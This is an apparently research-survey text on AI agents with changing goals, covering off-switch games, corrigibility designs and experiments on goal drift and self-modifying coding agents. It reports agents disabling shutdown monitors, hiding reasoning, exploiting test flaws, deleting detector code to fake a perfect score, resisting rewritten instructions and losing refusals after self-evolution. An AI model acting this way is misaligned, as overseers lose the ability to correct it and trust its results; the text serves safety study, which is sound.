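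James Joyce argues that a rational agent may sometimes choose what it knows it will regret. In *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, he discusses cases devised by Andy Egan in which deciding on an act changes what the agent believes about its consequences. In one case, a button kills all psychopaths, and the agent thinks only a psychopath would press it. If the agent decides to press, it concludes that it will die, and if it decides not to, it concludes that pressing would have been safe, so it regrets either decision. A rule against all foreseeable regret would forbid both choices. In lecture notes, Joyce (2009) sets out a weaker rule that applies only when the agent has an option it would not regret, and then forbids any option it would regret.

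For an agent whose goal may change, the most important question is which changes Desire Reflection covers. According to a note in the published version of *No Regrets*, people can foreseeably change their tastes without violating the principle. Joyce's notes state a weak version for desires that change only because the agent gets new evidence. The cup-maker's change on New Year's Eve is not of this kind, so the principle gives the cup-maker no reason to start wanting paperclips in December.

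A blog post called *Desire Reflection* discusses a version that uses conditional desires. If D₁ is how desirable the agent finds something now and D₂ how desirable it will find it later, then

D₁(A | D₂(A) = x) = x.

The agent should value A at x now, on the assumption that it will later value A at x. The post derives this from the corresponding principle for beliefs, provided the agent will change its mind only by responding rationally to new information. It compares other changes of mind to a knock on the head. If the agent will value A at x only after learning something that justifies that value, then assuming it will later hold that value amounts to assuming the evidence for it.

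The conditional version is a better test for damage than comparing averages. Suppose an agent values a cup at 10, and a faulty memory chip will either raise this to 13 or lower it to 7, with equal probability. The average is 10, so the agent's present value matches the value it expects to have later. But if we tell the agent that it will value a cup at 13, it learns only which way the chip will fail, so it has no reason to value cups more highly now.

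The distinction affects which plant to build. Suppose the agent has probability q of learning that its goal requires paperclips, and probability r of being damaged in a way that makes it want them. The cup plant is worth 10(1 − q) by the agent's present goal, because cups are useless only if the agent learns that its goal requires paperclips. The adaptable plant is worth 7(1 − r), because a damaged agent would use it to make the wrong thing. The adaptable plant is better if q is above 0.3 + 0.7r. If q and r are both 0.35, the agent will probably end up wanting to make paperclips, but it should still build the cup plant.

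To apply this, the agent must judge whether a future change in its goals would come from learning or from damage, and it may mistake learning for damage because the lesson is unwelcome. Some changes come from neither. A person may lose interest in chess and take up gardening without having learned anything that counts against chess or suffered any damage to her mind.

### Giving each self a say

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers somebody who will prefer to be single if he marries and will prefer to be married if he stays single. Bykvist argues that the person should compare how he would feel about being married while married with how he would feel about being single while single, and ignore how he would feel about a life he never leads. If he would rate marriage at 4 while married and single life at 5 while single, he should stay single, even though he will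 then rate marriage above 5.

This gives the man an answer, but it seems to favour lives that make a person easy to please. Consider again the novelist who could take a pill that would make her content to stare at a wall. If she would rate that life at 10 while living it, but would rate a life of writing at only 6 while living that one, this comparison implies that she should take the pill. We could exclude attitudes that come from pills, but then we would need an independent standard for which attitudes count.

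In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), Pettigrew proposes instead that a decision should reflect what all of a person's selves value. He compares the selves to artisans who each work on a different part of the same clock. The person choosing takes a weighted average of the utilities that her past, present and later selves give to each option. For each option, the only later selves she counts are those that would exist if she chose it.

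This gives even past selves some influence. Suppose the young Russian valued giving the land away at 10 and keeping it at 0, but in middle age values them at 2 and 8. If his younger self gets weight a and his present self gets 1 − a, giving the land away is worth 2 + 8a and keeping it is worth 8 − 8a. He should give it away if a is above 0.375, even if he never signed anything.

Suppose the agent choosing a plant gives weight w to whatever goal it will have later and 1 − w to its present goal. If p is the chance that its goal changes, the cup plant is worth 10(1 − wp) and the adaptable plant 7(1 − p + wp). If the goal is certain to change, the agent should build the adaptable plant only if w is above about 0.59. If the chance of a change is 50%, w must be above about 0.76. An agent that gave its present and later goals equal weight would therefore always build the cup plant.

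The main difficulty is choosing the weights. Pettigrew asks whether the self making the decision should count for more than the others. An agent that cares only about cups has no reason to set w above zero, even if it is told that its later self is also itself. Too large a weight is also dangerous. In the earlier example of the chess player that could give itself a perfect score, the edit was worth 1.5 by the old goal and 10 by the new one, while honest play was worth 6. If the later goal has more than about 53% of the weight, the agent makes the edit.

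A weighted average also requires a common scale. A utility function that scores each paperclip at 2 represents the same preferences for paperclips as one that scores each at 1, so the later goal doesn't determine how many cups a paperclip is worth. That exchange rate affects the decision. If the agent judges the result by whatever goal it then has, and a paperclip counts as much as a cup, the adaptable plant is better when p exceeds 0.3. The threshold rises to about 0.46 if a paperclip counts half as much as a cup, and falls to about 0.18 if it counts twice as much. Strotz had already seen this problem, because he thought of a person over time as many individuals, whose utilities were as hard to compare as those of different people.

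Two other proposals try to avoid weights. One is to look for a preference that stays the same throughout. Pettigrew's example is somebody who prefers a rollercoaster at twenty and a steam train at ninety, but who at both ages wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure. This proposal resembles the claim that the cup-maker has a single dated goal. Pettigrew objects that in a case like becoming a parent, it is hard to say what the constant preference would be.

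The other proposal is to ask which preferences the agent would prefer to have. But these higher-order preferences often change along with the others. The cup-maker now prefers to want cups, but in January it may prefer to want paperclips. Pettigrew also asks why higher-order preferences should have priority at all, since an agent could resolve a conflict by changing those instead.

### Experiences that cannot be valued in advance

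So far the agent has known what its later goals might be and how it would value the results. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the philosopher L. A. Paul argues that people often lack this knowledge when making their most important decisions. Somebody who has never had a child cannot know what having one will be like, and the experience may also change what she cares about. She therefore cannot assign a utility to being a parent, so she cannot calculate which choice has the highest expected utility. Paul suggests that she might decide by asking whether she wants to find out what she and her life would become.

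Strohmaier and Messerli's *Preference Change* treats transformative experience and choosing for changing selves as parts of the problem of how to choose rationally when our preferences might change. The usual objection to Paul is that decision theory can treat an unknown utility like any other unknown. If other parents' reports suggest a 70% chance that parenthood is worth 10 to a woman and a 30% chance that it is worth −5, its expected utility is 5.5, so she should choose it if her present life is worth 4. Paul replies that someone who chooses this way bases her decision on statistics about other people instead of her own view of how to live.

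That reply has little force for an agent that needs only the numbers, but the numbers depend on whose values the reports reflect. Parents rate parenthood by the values they hold as parents, so a would-be parent who relies on their ratings has already given weight to the values she might have later.

A program could get better evidence than a person can by copying itself, changing the copy's goal and studying the result. For example, a program with the goal of making cups could give its copy the goal of making paperclips. If asked about the change, the copy would probably approve, since it is making paperclips. The program could also judge the change by its own goal, by counting the cups the copy makes. It would then know how many fewer cups the change would lead to, but not how much weight to give the copy's approval.

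## Agents that are still learning what their goal is

Designers can build an agent whose final goal never changes but which doesn't yet know what that goal requires. Researchers call this design value learning. For example, a household robot might have the goal of making whatever drink its owner wants, without knowing whether she wants tea or coffee. Like the agent that makes whatever a town needs, this robot changes only its beliefs when it learns. It therefore has no reason to switch off its own learning, unlike Everitt and colleagues' household robot.

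### Weighing the possible goals

A value learner gives a probability to each utility function that might be the right one. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, proposed that it score an action a by

V(a) = Σₕ P(h | a) Σ_U P(U | h) U(h).

Here h is a complete history that might follow the action, U is a candidate utility function, and P(U | h) is the probability that U is the right one, given everything that happens in h.

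Suppose the robot is 70% sure that its owner wants tea, and the right drink is worth 1 and the wrong one 0. Making tea at once has an expected value of 0.7. If the robot can find out which drink she wants by asking, and the delay reduces the value by 0.1, then asking is worth 0.9, because the robot will make the right drink whatever she answers. It therefore asks before making anything.

LessWrong's *value learning* compares Dewey's agent to AIXI because the agent considers every possible utility function. Nobody could run such a program, but designers could approximate it with a shorter list of utility functions. They would still have to decide what counts as evidence about the goal. A camera can show the robot that the kettle is boiling, but not whether boiling it was a good idea, so the designers have to specify how to infer what the owner wants from her words and actions.

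Learning about values also differs from learning about facts because an agent's present values affect how willing it is to learn new ones and whether it will manipulate the learning process (Armstrong, 2015, *Motivated Value Selection*).

### Why an uncertain agent lets a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that wants to maximise a person's utility but is unsure what that utility is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the robot off. She knows what the action is worth to her and allows it only if it is good for her.

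Suppose the robot thinks the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching itself off has a value of 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when it is worth 10 and stops it otherwise. Waiting therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 = 6, so the robot does best to wait and leave its off switch working.

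In general, if U is the utility of the action, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

Δ = min{P(U > 0) · E[U | U > 0], P(U < 0) · E[−U | U < 0]}.

In the example, this is the smaller of 6 and 4. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be good or bad. Even a robot that is 99% sure the action is good does slightly better by waiting, since waiting is worth 9.9 and acting is worth 9.8.

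The robot defers because its owner's choice depends on what the action is worth. Suppose a thunderstorm has a 40% chance of cutting the power, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting out the storm is worth 0.6 × 2, or 1.2, so the robot would rather act first. The robot can therefore protect itself from lightning and still let its owner switch it off. A robot that is already certain of its utility function learns nothing from her choice, so it has no reason to let her overrule it if she might be wrong. This is why the realistic agent resists correction.

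### When the agent stops deferring

Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. If the robot is 60% sure that the action is good, acting is worth 2 and waiting is worth 0.6 × 10(1 − e) − 0.4 × 10e, or 6 − 10e, so waiting is better only if e is below 0.4. If the robot is 95% sure, acting is worth 9 and waiting is worth 9.5 − 10e, so e must be below 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, the robot waits only if it thinks the person is less likely than the robot to be wrong.

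This is sometimes what we would want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. They also analyse a person who errs more often when less is at stake. If the robot's belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|P(C),

where π′ is how steeply the person's chance of allowing the action rises with its utility, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. More uncertainty favours waiting, and a less discerning person favours acting. But designers can't fix the problem by making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants, because it would then choose its proposals badly. This costs more when the robot has more actions to choose from.

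*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) shows that even a small error rate can stop an AI from deferring to its user. An assistant thinks that booking a certain hotel is worth somewhere between −10 and 90 to its user, with every value equally likely. Booking at once has an expected value of 40, and asking a user who never errs has an expected value of 40.5. If her answer has more than about a 1.2% chance of being misleading, the assistant books without asking. At 2%, it would still be willing to hear her answer, but it would book whatever she said.

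Neth's main objection is that the agent's deference depends on its prior, the probabilities it starts with. The design was supposed to spare designers from writing down exactly what people want, but writing a correct prior may be just as hard.

The person may also know less than the agent. Garber, Subramani and colleagues write in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* that earlier theoretical work assumed people know everything the AI knows, but that the worrying cases are often those where the AI has a lot of private information. Such an agent may expect a well-meaning person to stop a good action only because she hasn't seen the evidence for it.

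An agent can also stop deferring to a person because it has a better source of evidence about the goal. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that the person's choice is the only such evidence in their game. If there were other evidence, the robot might disable its off switch, study that evidence and then decide for itself. Suppose the person errs 5% of the time, and her old messages would give the robot the right answer 98% of the time. Waiting for her is worth 5.5 and relying on the messages is worth 5.8, so the robot disables the switch.

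A robot can safely ignore a mistaken order if it has learned the right goal, but it is dangerous if it has become confident of the wrong one. This will happen if its prior gives the true goal a probability of zero, because no evidence can raise a probability from zero. For example, a robot that considers only the goals of making tea and making coffee will become more confident of one of them, even if its owner wants to be left alone.

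Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of a similar error. A plan is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and a safe alternative is worth 1. The person knows the plan's value and gives the agent orders. But there is a 10% chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the agent thinks the plan is worth either 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the faulty agent carries out the plan whatever the person orders, even a shutdown. In 5% of cases the agent is faulty and the plan is worth −50, so she loses 2.5 on average from these cases. She can never gain more than 2, so no way of giving orders makes the agent worth having. Carey notes that a wrong prior can cause the same problem.

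One proposed safeguard, which Carey credits to Milli and colleagues, has the agent obey for a fixed number of steps while checking whether its model predicts the person's orders. If the model predicts them badly, the agent defers permanently. This safeguard can fail when the agent cannot tell a good action from a bad one that resembles it. The agent counts a correct prediction every time the person orders the good action, so it passes the trial, starts choosing for itself, and performs the bad one.

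Even an agent with a sound prior may not be able to identify the true goal from the evidence. Suppose a woman wants coffee, which she can get only in the kitchen. A robot watching her thinks it equally likely that she wants coffee specifically or would accept any hot drink, which she could get in the kitchen or from a machine downstairs. If she goes to the kitchen, the robot becomes only two-thirds sure that she wants coffee, assuming that someone with two equally good options picks either with equal probability. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that in cases like this, seeing a person act once leaves the agent uncertain of the goal, even if the person acts perfectly rationally. The remaining uncertainty gives the agent a reason to ask the person what they want.

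### Steering what one learns

In Dewey's formula, the probability of each goal depends on the whole history, including the agent's own actions. An agent may therefore be able to choose actions that lead it to "learn" an easy goal. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes two ways this can happen.

A learning process is riggable if the agent's policy can change which goal it should expect to learn. To rule this out, the average reward function that the agent will end up with,

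Σₕ P(h | π) Σ_R P(R | h) R,

must be the same for every policy π, and must remain so whatever has happened already. R is a reward function, which plays the same role here as a utility function.

A learning process is uninfluenceable if the state of the world fixes the probability of each goal and the agent's actions only help it find out which state the world is in. Otherwise, the process is influenceable. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

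Suppose an agent must become a banker or a doctor and asks one parent which it should be. Whatever that parent says becomes its goal. Being a banker is easier, so the agent will earn a reward of 10 if its goal is banking and 1 if its goal is medicine. The table shows how the same learning rule behaves under three beliefs about the parents.

| What the agent believes about the parents | Chance of "banker" from the mother | Chance of "banker" from the father | Learning process |
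|---|---|---|---|
| They agree, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Uninfluenceable |
| They answer independently, and either answer is equally likely | 50% | 50% | Influenceable but unriggable |
| The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor" | 100% | 0% | Riggable |

In the last row, the agent asks its mother and earns 10. It would ask her even if doing so reduced its reward by 1 under either goal, since 9 is still more than the 1 it would earn by asking its father. Asking the father would avoid that loss and so be better by both the banking goal and the medical goal, yet the agent still asks its mother. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses an action that is certain to leave it worse off by every goal it might learn. For any riggable process, some relabelling of the rewards would make the agent choose such an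 action.

When the parents answer independently, the agent can't favour banking on average. But if they happen to disagree, no fact settles which goal is right until the agent picks a parent. The danger is clearer in another example, where a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess. The agent's goal is to win, but before the toss it can choose to have that goal reversed, so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way there is a 50% chance that it will want white to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses its goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

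Armstrong and colleagues address this problem by defining the goal by what would have happened under a fixed default policy. For example, an agent told to maximise whatever reward its designers will write down in an hour can write the note itself. If the goal is instead the reward they would have written had they never switched the agent on, a forged note gives the agent no information about that goal.

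The experiment used a small grid where the agent could walk to either parent, some money or a stethoscope. Each step lowered its score by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever its mother would say if it went straight to her. The table shows both agents' scores on that goal.

| Parents' answers | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward | What the counterfactual agent does | Its reward |
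|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor", both known | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | Takes the money directly | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor", both known | Asks nobody and takes the money | −0.1 | Takes the stethoscope directly | 0.9 |
| Independent and unknown | Asks the father, who is nearer | 2.45 | Asks the mother | 5.0 |

In the second case, the ordinary agent knows what its parents would say but avoids asking them. Until it asks, its goal counts as half banking, so it credits itself with 4.9 for taking the money.

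Making a learning process uninfluenceable makes it harder to correct later. Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. For example, they would have to define "asking" and "parent" in terms that still make sense when the agent adopts a better model of the world.

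### Making an agent accept a new goal

A value learner treats correction as evidence, which it can discount. Other designs aim to make an agent accept a new goal whatever it believes about the old one. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes Soares and colleagues' 2015 definition, under which a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents usually have reasons to resist. Carey summarises the requirements Soares and colleagues set for such an agent. It should shut down when someone presses a shutdown button, have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and build other agents only if they also obey the button.

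Simple approaches fail at least one of these requirements. Carey considers an agent with a hard-coded rule to shut down when a button is pressed. The rule works if the agent can't avoid the button, but an agent that knows about the rule may avoid any situation in which the button works. Designers could instead give it a large reward for shutting down, but then it will shut itself down even when nothing is wrong.

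Utility indifference, which Armstrong proposed in 2010 and Soares and colleagues developed, sets the reward for shutting down more carefully. An agent that is shut down receives exactly the utility it expected from continuing. Suppose a robot expects a utility of 10 from finishing its work and 0 from shutting down. The designers add 10 to the utility of shutting down, which makes the robot indifferent to whether anybody presses the shutdown button.

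But the robot also has no incentive to keep the button working. If dismantling it would reduce the robot's reward by 0.1, the robot leaves it alone. If the robot can use the parts for something worth 0.1, it dismantles the button and gets 10.1. For the same reason, it might not build a button into its successor. Carey also considers adjusting the compensating reward to cancel any gain from avoiding shutdown. The robot would then be indifferent among its best options, and the design wouldn't determine which one it chose. If it broke ties by obeying the person, it would have to obey whenever its actions affected the chance of shutdown, and would have little autonomy left.

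Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, a preprint that first appeared in October 2025, proposes a way to convert almost any goal into one that accepts updates. The designers first let the agent refuse any update at no cost. Since refusing is free, the agent has no reason to spend effort on blocking updates in other ways. They then make it care only about its immediate reward, which for an action a is

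R(a) = Q(a, refuse) + δ if it accepts updates, and Q(a, refuse) if it refuses them.

Q(a, refuse) is the long-run value of action a, judged by the original goal and assuming that the agent refuses updates, and δ is a small bonus. The agent therefore plans as if it will keep its goal, but accepts an update if one comes.

Suppose a robot is walking to a target worth 10, whose value is multiplied by 0.9 with each step. The direct route takes four steps and crosses a tile that has a 50% chance of triggering a shutdown request. A detour past a button that disables the tile adds two steps. The bonus is 0.1.

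| Action | Value by the original goal | Reward after the transformation |
|---|---|---|
| Go directly and refuse shutdown | 6.56 | 6.56 |
| Go directly and accept shutdown | 3.28 | 6.66 |
| Disable the tile and refuse shutdown | 5.31 | 5.31 |
| Disable the tile and accept shutdown | 5.31 | 5.41 |

Under its original goal, the robot goes directly and refuses. If designers only removed the option to refuse, it would disable the tile. After the transformation, it goes directly and accepts.

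Hudson proves that the new goal is corrigible and that, until the first update request, the agent performs as well on the original goal as it did before. No other corrigible goal would lead to better performance. The agent also has no reason to tamper with its goal, because it receives its reward after choosing an action but before carrying it out. The proof assumes that the original goal doesn't refer to the agent's own goals, and that an action has the same effects whichever goal the agent has. The second assumption rules out cases like the thief who reads an agent's utility function.

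The theorem concerns incentives, so the agent might still disable the update channel for some other reason. Carey's robot, which gains 0.1 from the parts of its off switch, would still dismantle the switch after the transformation, because doing so has the highest long-run value under the original goal. Hudson acknowledges that an agent may prevent shutdown as a side effect, and may do serious damage before anyone requests an update.

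In a grid experiment, the transformed agent usually accepted shutdown through the approved channel and disabled the unapproved one, as intended. Agents trained with the ordinary goal, with extra rewards for updates, or with a hard-coded rule to accept updates almost never did both. In another experiment, where an update changed which fruit the agent should pick, large rewards for updates worked nearly as well as the transformation.

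Hudson also gave three language models programming tasks that they could pass only by exploiting flaws in the tests. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected such an exploit. The table gives the average for the three models.

| | Ordinary goal | Ordinary goal, told they could disable the monitor | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploited the tests | 91.7% | 87.0% | 92.2% |
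| Disabled the monitor | 0.0% | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 16.2% | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The effect is large, but Hudson only described the transformed goal in the prompt. The experiment shows that these models can follow a description of a corrigible goal, but not that training would give a model such a goal. The models also kept exploiting the tests, as expected, because the transformation preserves any flaws in the original goal until somebody corrects them.

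Another approach is to rank the agent's aims. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi divides the utility function into five parts: deference, keeping the off switch accessible, truthfulness, low impact and the task itself. The weights are far enough apart that no gain on a lower part can make up for a loss on a higher one. For example, if the task is worth at most 1 and the smallest loss of deference is 0.01, deference needs a weight above 100. Nayebi calls this the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in the off-switch game, and the proofs cover cases where the person can't see everything. Designers would have to define each part correctly, because an agent with a faulty measure of deference would give top priority to the wrong thing.

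### What the designs assume the agent knows

Value learning treats ignorance of the goal like ignorance of the world, and the agent can reduce both with evidence. This works only if the agent's prior includes the true goal and the agent interprets the evidence correctly. If a faulty memory chip makes the robot believe that its owner wants coffee, the robot will act as though it had learned this. The corrigibility transformation requires less, because the agent can be certain of a wrong goal and still accept a correction, but the people in charge have to notice the mistake.

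The designs largely assume that an agent knows what its own reasoning will conclude. The argument for deferring resembles I. J. Good's theorem that free information never makes an agent expect to do worse. Neth points out that the theorem requires the agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating takes too much computing in general, so a real agent should allow for mistakes. In the example with utilities of +10 and −10, if the robot hears a truthful answer but has probability m of drawing the opposite conclusion, listening is worth 6 − 10m. The robot does better not to listen if m is above 0.4. Hudson's agent similarly needs good estimates of the long-run value of each action, which in practice would come from another trained part of the network.

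Researchers have paid the least attention to agents that don't know what effects self-modification will have. Armstrong and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its actions affect what it will learn. To extend the transformation to agents that build successors, Hudson penalises every action that creates an incorrigible successor, but takes the list of such actions as given. Hudson suggests that, for now, the list could consist of actions that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. An agent that doesn't know what goal its training will produce could not tell which actions belong on the list.

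## What has been measured in AI systems that change themselves

In a system built on a language model, "goal" can refer to three things. It can be an instruction in the text the model reads, such as "maximise the fund's profits". It can be a tendency, such as avoiding writing passwords into code, that comes from the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training. Or it can be a scoring rule that the program around the model uses to choose which versions of the system to keep. Any of these can change while the others stay the same. For example, a model may stop following its instruction even though its weights never change.

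Most of the theory is about an agent that foresees what a modification will do before deciding whether to make it. The experiments below mostly test narrower questions, such as whether a system keeps following an instruction over a long run or whether its improvements have side effects.

### Instructions under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, had language models manage a simulated investment fund. They told the model either to maximise profits or to minimise the emissions of the companies in the fund, and no stock served both goals. At each simulated three-month step, the model received new prices and traded. It also received news stories and emails containing arguments for the other goal, but no instruction to switch.

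The drift score measures how far this pressure lowers the share of a model's budget that goes into the right stocks, so a fall from 80% to 60% gives a score of 0.2. The researchers tested four models from 2024: Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. After 30 steps, they scored between 0.51 and 0.93 when the goal was profit, and between 0.25 and 0.37 when it was low emissions. Drift fell sharply when the instruction added that the stated goal was the model's only one and that it should ignore the other. Some of the drift may therefore have come from how the models interpreted the instruction, since a fund manager told to maximise profits might reasonably think that the investors' objections still count.

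In a harder test, the models had to pursue profits for up to 64 steps, as a means to the emissions goal, and then detect when to switch. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no drift in what it bought in any of 240 runs, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after a profit phase of only 16 steps. The models were generally worse at selling their old stocks than at buying the right new ones.

This looks like Pei Wang's goal alienation, in which a derived goal outlasts the goal it came from, but the cause may be simpler. The models seem to have been copying the pattern of their own past actions. When Arike and colleagues replaced the profit phase with a meaningless message of the same length, most models drifted much less. When they replaced the models' earlier replies with random strings, drift rose with the number of such replies. Most of the correlations behind the copying explanation were not statistically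 significant, so they call the evidence only suggestive.

*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the profit test with a more explicit instruction. Over 30 steps, GPT-4o mini drifted from its goal, but five newer models did not, apart from small fluctuations. The researchers then had the newer models take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Only GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the goal.

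The result depends heavily on the setting. In a second simulation, the models ordered a queue of emergency patients and had to put insured patients first, while messages and patient deaths gave them reasons to treat the most serious cases first. When the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini, only Qwen3-235B still drifted noticeably. Menon and colleagues suspect that the models recovered more easily because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund. They ran this simulation only five times per experiment, versus ten for the fund.

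A successor can thus have the right instruction and sound weights and still adopt its predecessor's mistakes from the record it reads. In Tětek and colleagues' worst case, each agent may hand over to a less careful one, whereas here even a more careful successor went wrong. This supports the proposal by Finnveden and his co-authors to put important decisions to a fresh copy of a system and tell it only what it needs to know. But the researchers arranged the handover, so no model chose its successor and no successor could decide how much of the record to read.

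### Instructions that conflict with training

In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents twelve tasks in a row, with a standing instruction that favoured one value over another. In one test, the agents were told to skip a security check to make a payment program faster, while comments in the code gave reasons for keeping the check. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction at first, but by the ninth task it was breaking it in every run. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 mostly followed it throughout.

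The agents were generally more willing to drop an instruction that conflicted with security or privacy than to drop security or privacy itself. GPT-5 mini, for example, followed an instruction to send out user records with names attached when nobody objected, but removed the names almost every time once privacy concerns appeared in the code comments. Grok Code Fast 1 was an exception. When instructed to protect privacy, it sometimes sent the full records after the comments included arguments that they would be more useful.

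GPT-5 mini abandoned its instruction, probably because of a tendency in its weights, which stayed the same. Its goal therefore drifted if "goal" means the instruction, but not if it means the trained tendency. Saebo and colleagues point out that an attacker who can add comments to the code could exploit this tendency by inventing a security concern. The experiment does not show that the model would protect the tendency from retraining, because nothing in the test threatened to change its weights.

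According to Arike and colleagues, Greenblatt and colleagues found in 2024 that language models sometimes try to prevent changes to their values without being told to. Menon and colleagues tested later models on goals set by instructions rather than by training. After a model had pursued profits for 15 steps, the researchers rewrote its original instruction to call for low emissions. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profits. The GPT and Gemini models switched at once, and the version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched too.

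The models that kept pursuing their old goal behaved as if they were protecting it, but they may have missed the new instruction or copied their earlier actions. Unlike the agent in Omohundro's argument, they also had no chance to reject the change before the researchers made it.

### Programs that rewrite their own code

The Gödel machine rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite is useful. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, which consists of a language model, a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. It then repeats the following steps:

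1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents with high scores and few offspring, but any agent may be picked.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results and proposes a new feature.
3. The parent adds the feature to its own code, which produces a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored lower than its parent.

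After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50.0% of the tasks it was given from SWE-bench, a collection of repair jobs on real open-source software, up from 20.0% for the first agent. In a separate run on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. One new feature let the agent replace a few lines of a file instead of rewriting the whole file. Another had it make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

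The improvements also carried over to other models and tests. When a newer language model replaced the original, the first agent solved 19.0% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved agent solved 59.5%. The agent that had evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored lower than their parents, so a rule that kept only immediate improvements would have discarded them.

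These results show that a system can improve itself without proving anything about its successors. But the system gives up the guarantee a proof would provide, because a good score on some tasks does not show how an agent will behave on others. The results provide little evidence about goal preservation, since the system could not change its own goal. The scoring rule, the rule for picking parents and the language model's weights were all outside the code it could edit.

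The system could still raise its score without doing the task. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues used the system to correct a fault in which the language model made up tool calls and their results instead of using the tools. To detect the fault, they had the agent's code record special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool call.

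One agent got a perfect score of 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that recorded the markers, despite an instruction not to change them, which disabled the detector but left the fault in place. Another agent scored 1.67 with a partial but genuine solution, which included deleting imaginary tool calls from the model's output. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents because agents cheated this way more often when they could read it.

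The scoring rule stayed the same, but the evidence it used was no longer reliable. The same is true of Omohundro's chess robot, which edits its own count of wins. Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover such tampering. The case does not show that the agent was trying to deceive anyone, because the system favours changes that score well, whatever the reason for them.

Later systems extend the method. According to the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by how productive all of an agent's descendants are, and Live-SWE-Agent rewrites its tools while working on a task. Judging an agent by its descendants is closer to the original Gödel machine, which accounts for everything that follows from a rewrite. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two other systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can edit the procedure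 they use to modify themselves. When a system can edit more of this process, its designers can rely less on any part of it staying fixed.

### Losing safe behaviour

A system that improves its score may lose good behaviour that the score does not measure. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) looked for such losses in agents that trained on their own data, stored memories, made tools or rearranged the steps of their work.

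In a method called Absolute Zero, a language model invents programming problems and learns by solving them, which changes its weights. Shao and colleagues found that every model they tested after this kind of training had become less safe, although the problems need not contain anything harmful. Safety declined gradually in two models that they trained for 200 steps. Further safety training raised one model's rate of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its original rate. An agent that learned to operate a computer by practising on its own failures stopped refusing harmful requests and no longer avoided phishing sites.

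These results count against Everitt and colleagues' assumption that an agent knows what each self-modification will do, since the models' safeguards weakened as their programming improved, and nothing in the training problems indicated that this would happen. But the models chose only the problems, and people chose the training method. Training on data that people select can also weaken a model's safeguards, so the effect may have little to do with models choosing their own problems. A model that stops refusing harmful requests also may have lost a habit rather than gained a new goal.

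An AI system's memory and workflow can change without any change to its weights. In one experiment, a coding agent saved lessons from three rounds of ordinary software tasks. In another, a search program rearranged a different agent's steps to improve its programming. Shao and colleagues then asked both agents to write harmful software, and later repeated the test with a warning added to the agents' instructions.

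| What changed | Result | Before | After | After, with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Refused the request | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | Wrote harmful software | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Refused the request | 36.3% | 5.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | Wrote harmful software | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

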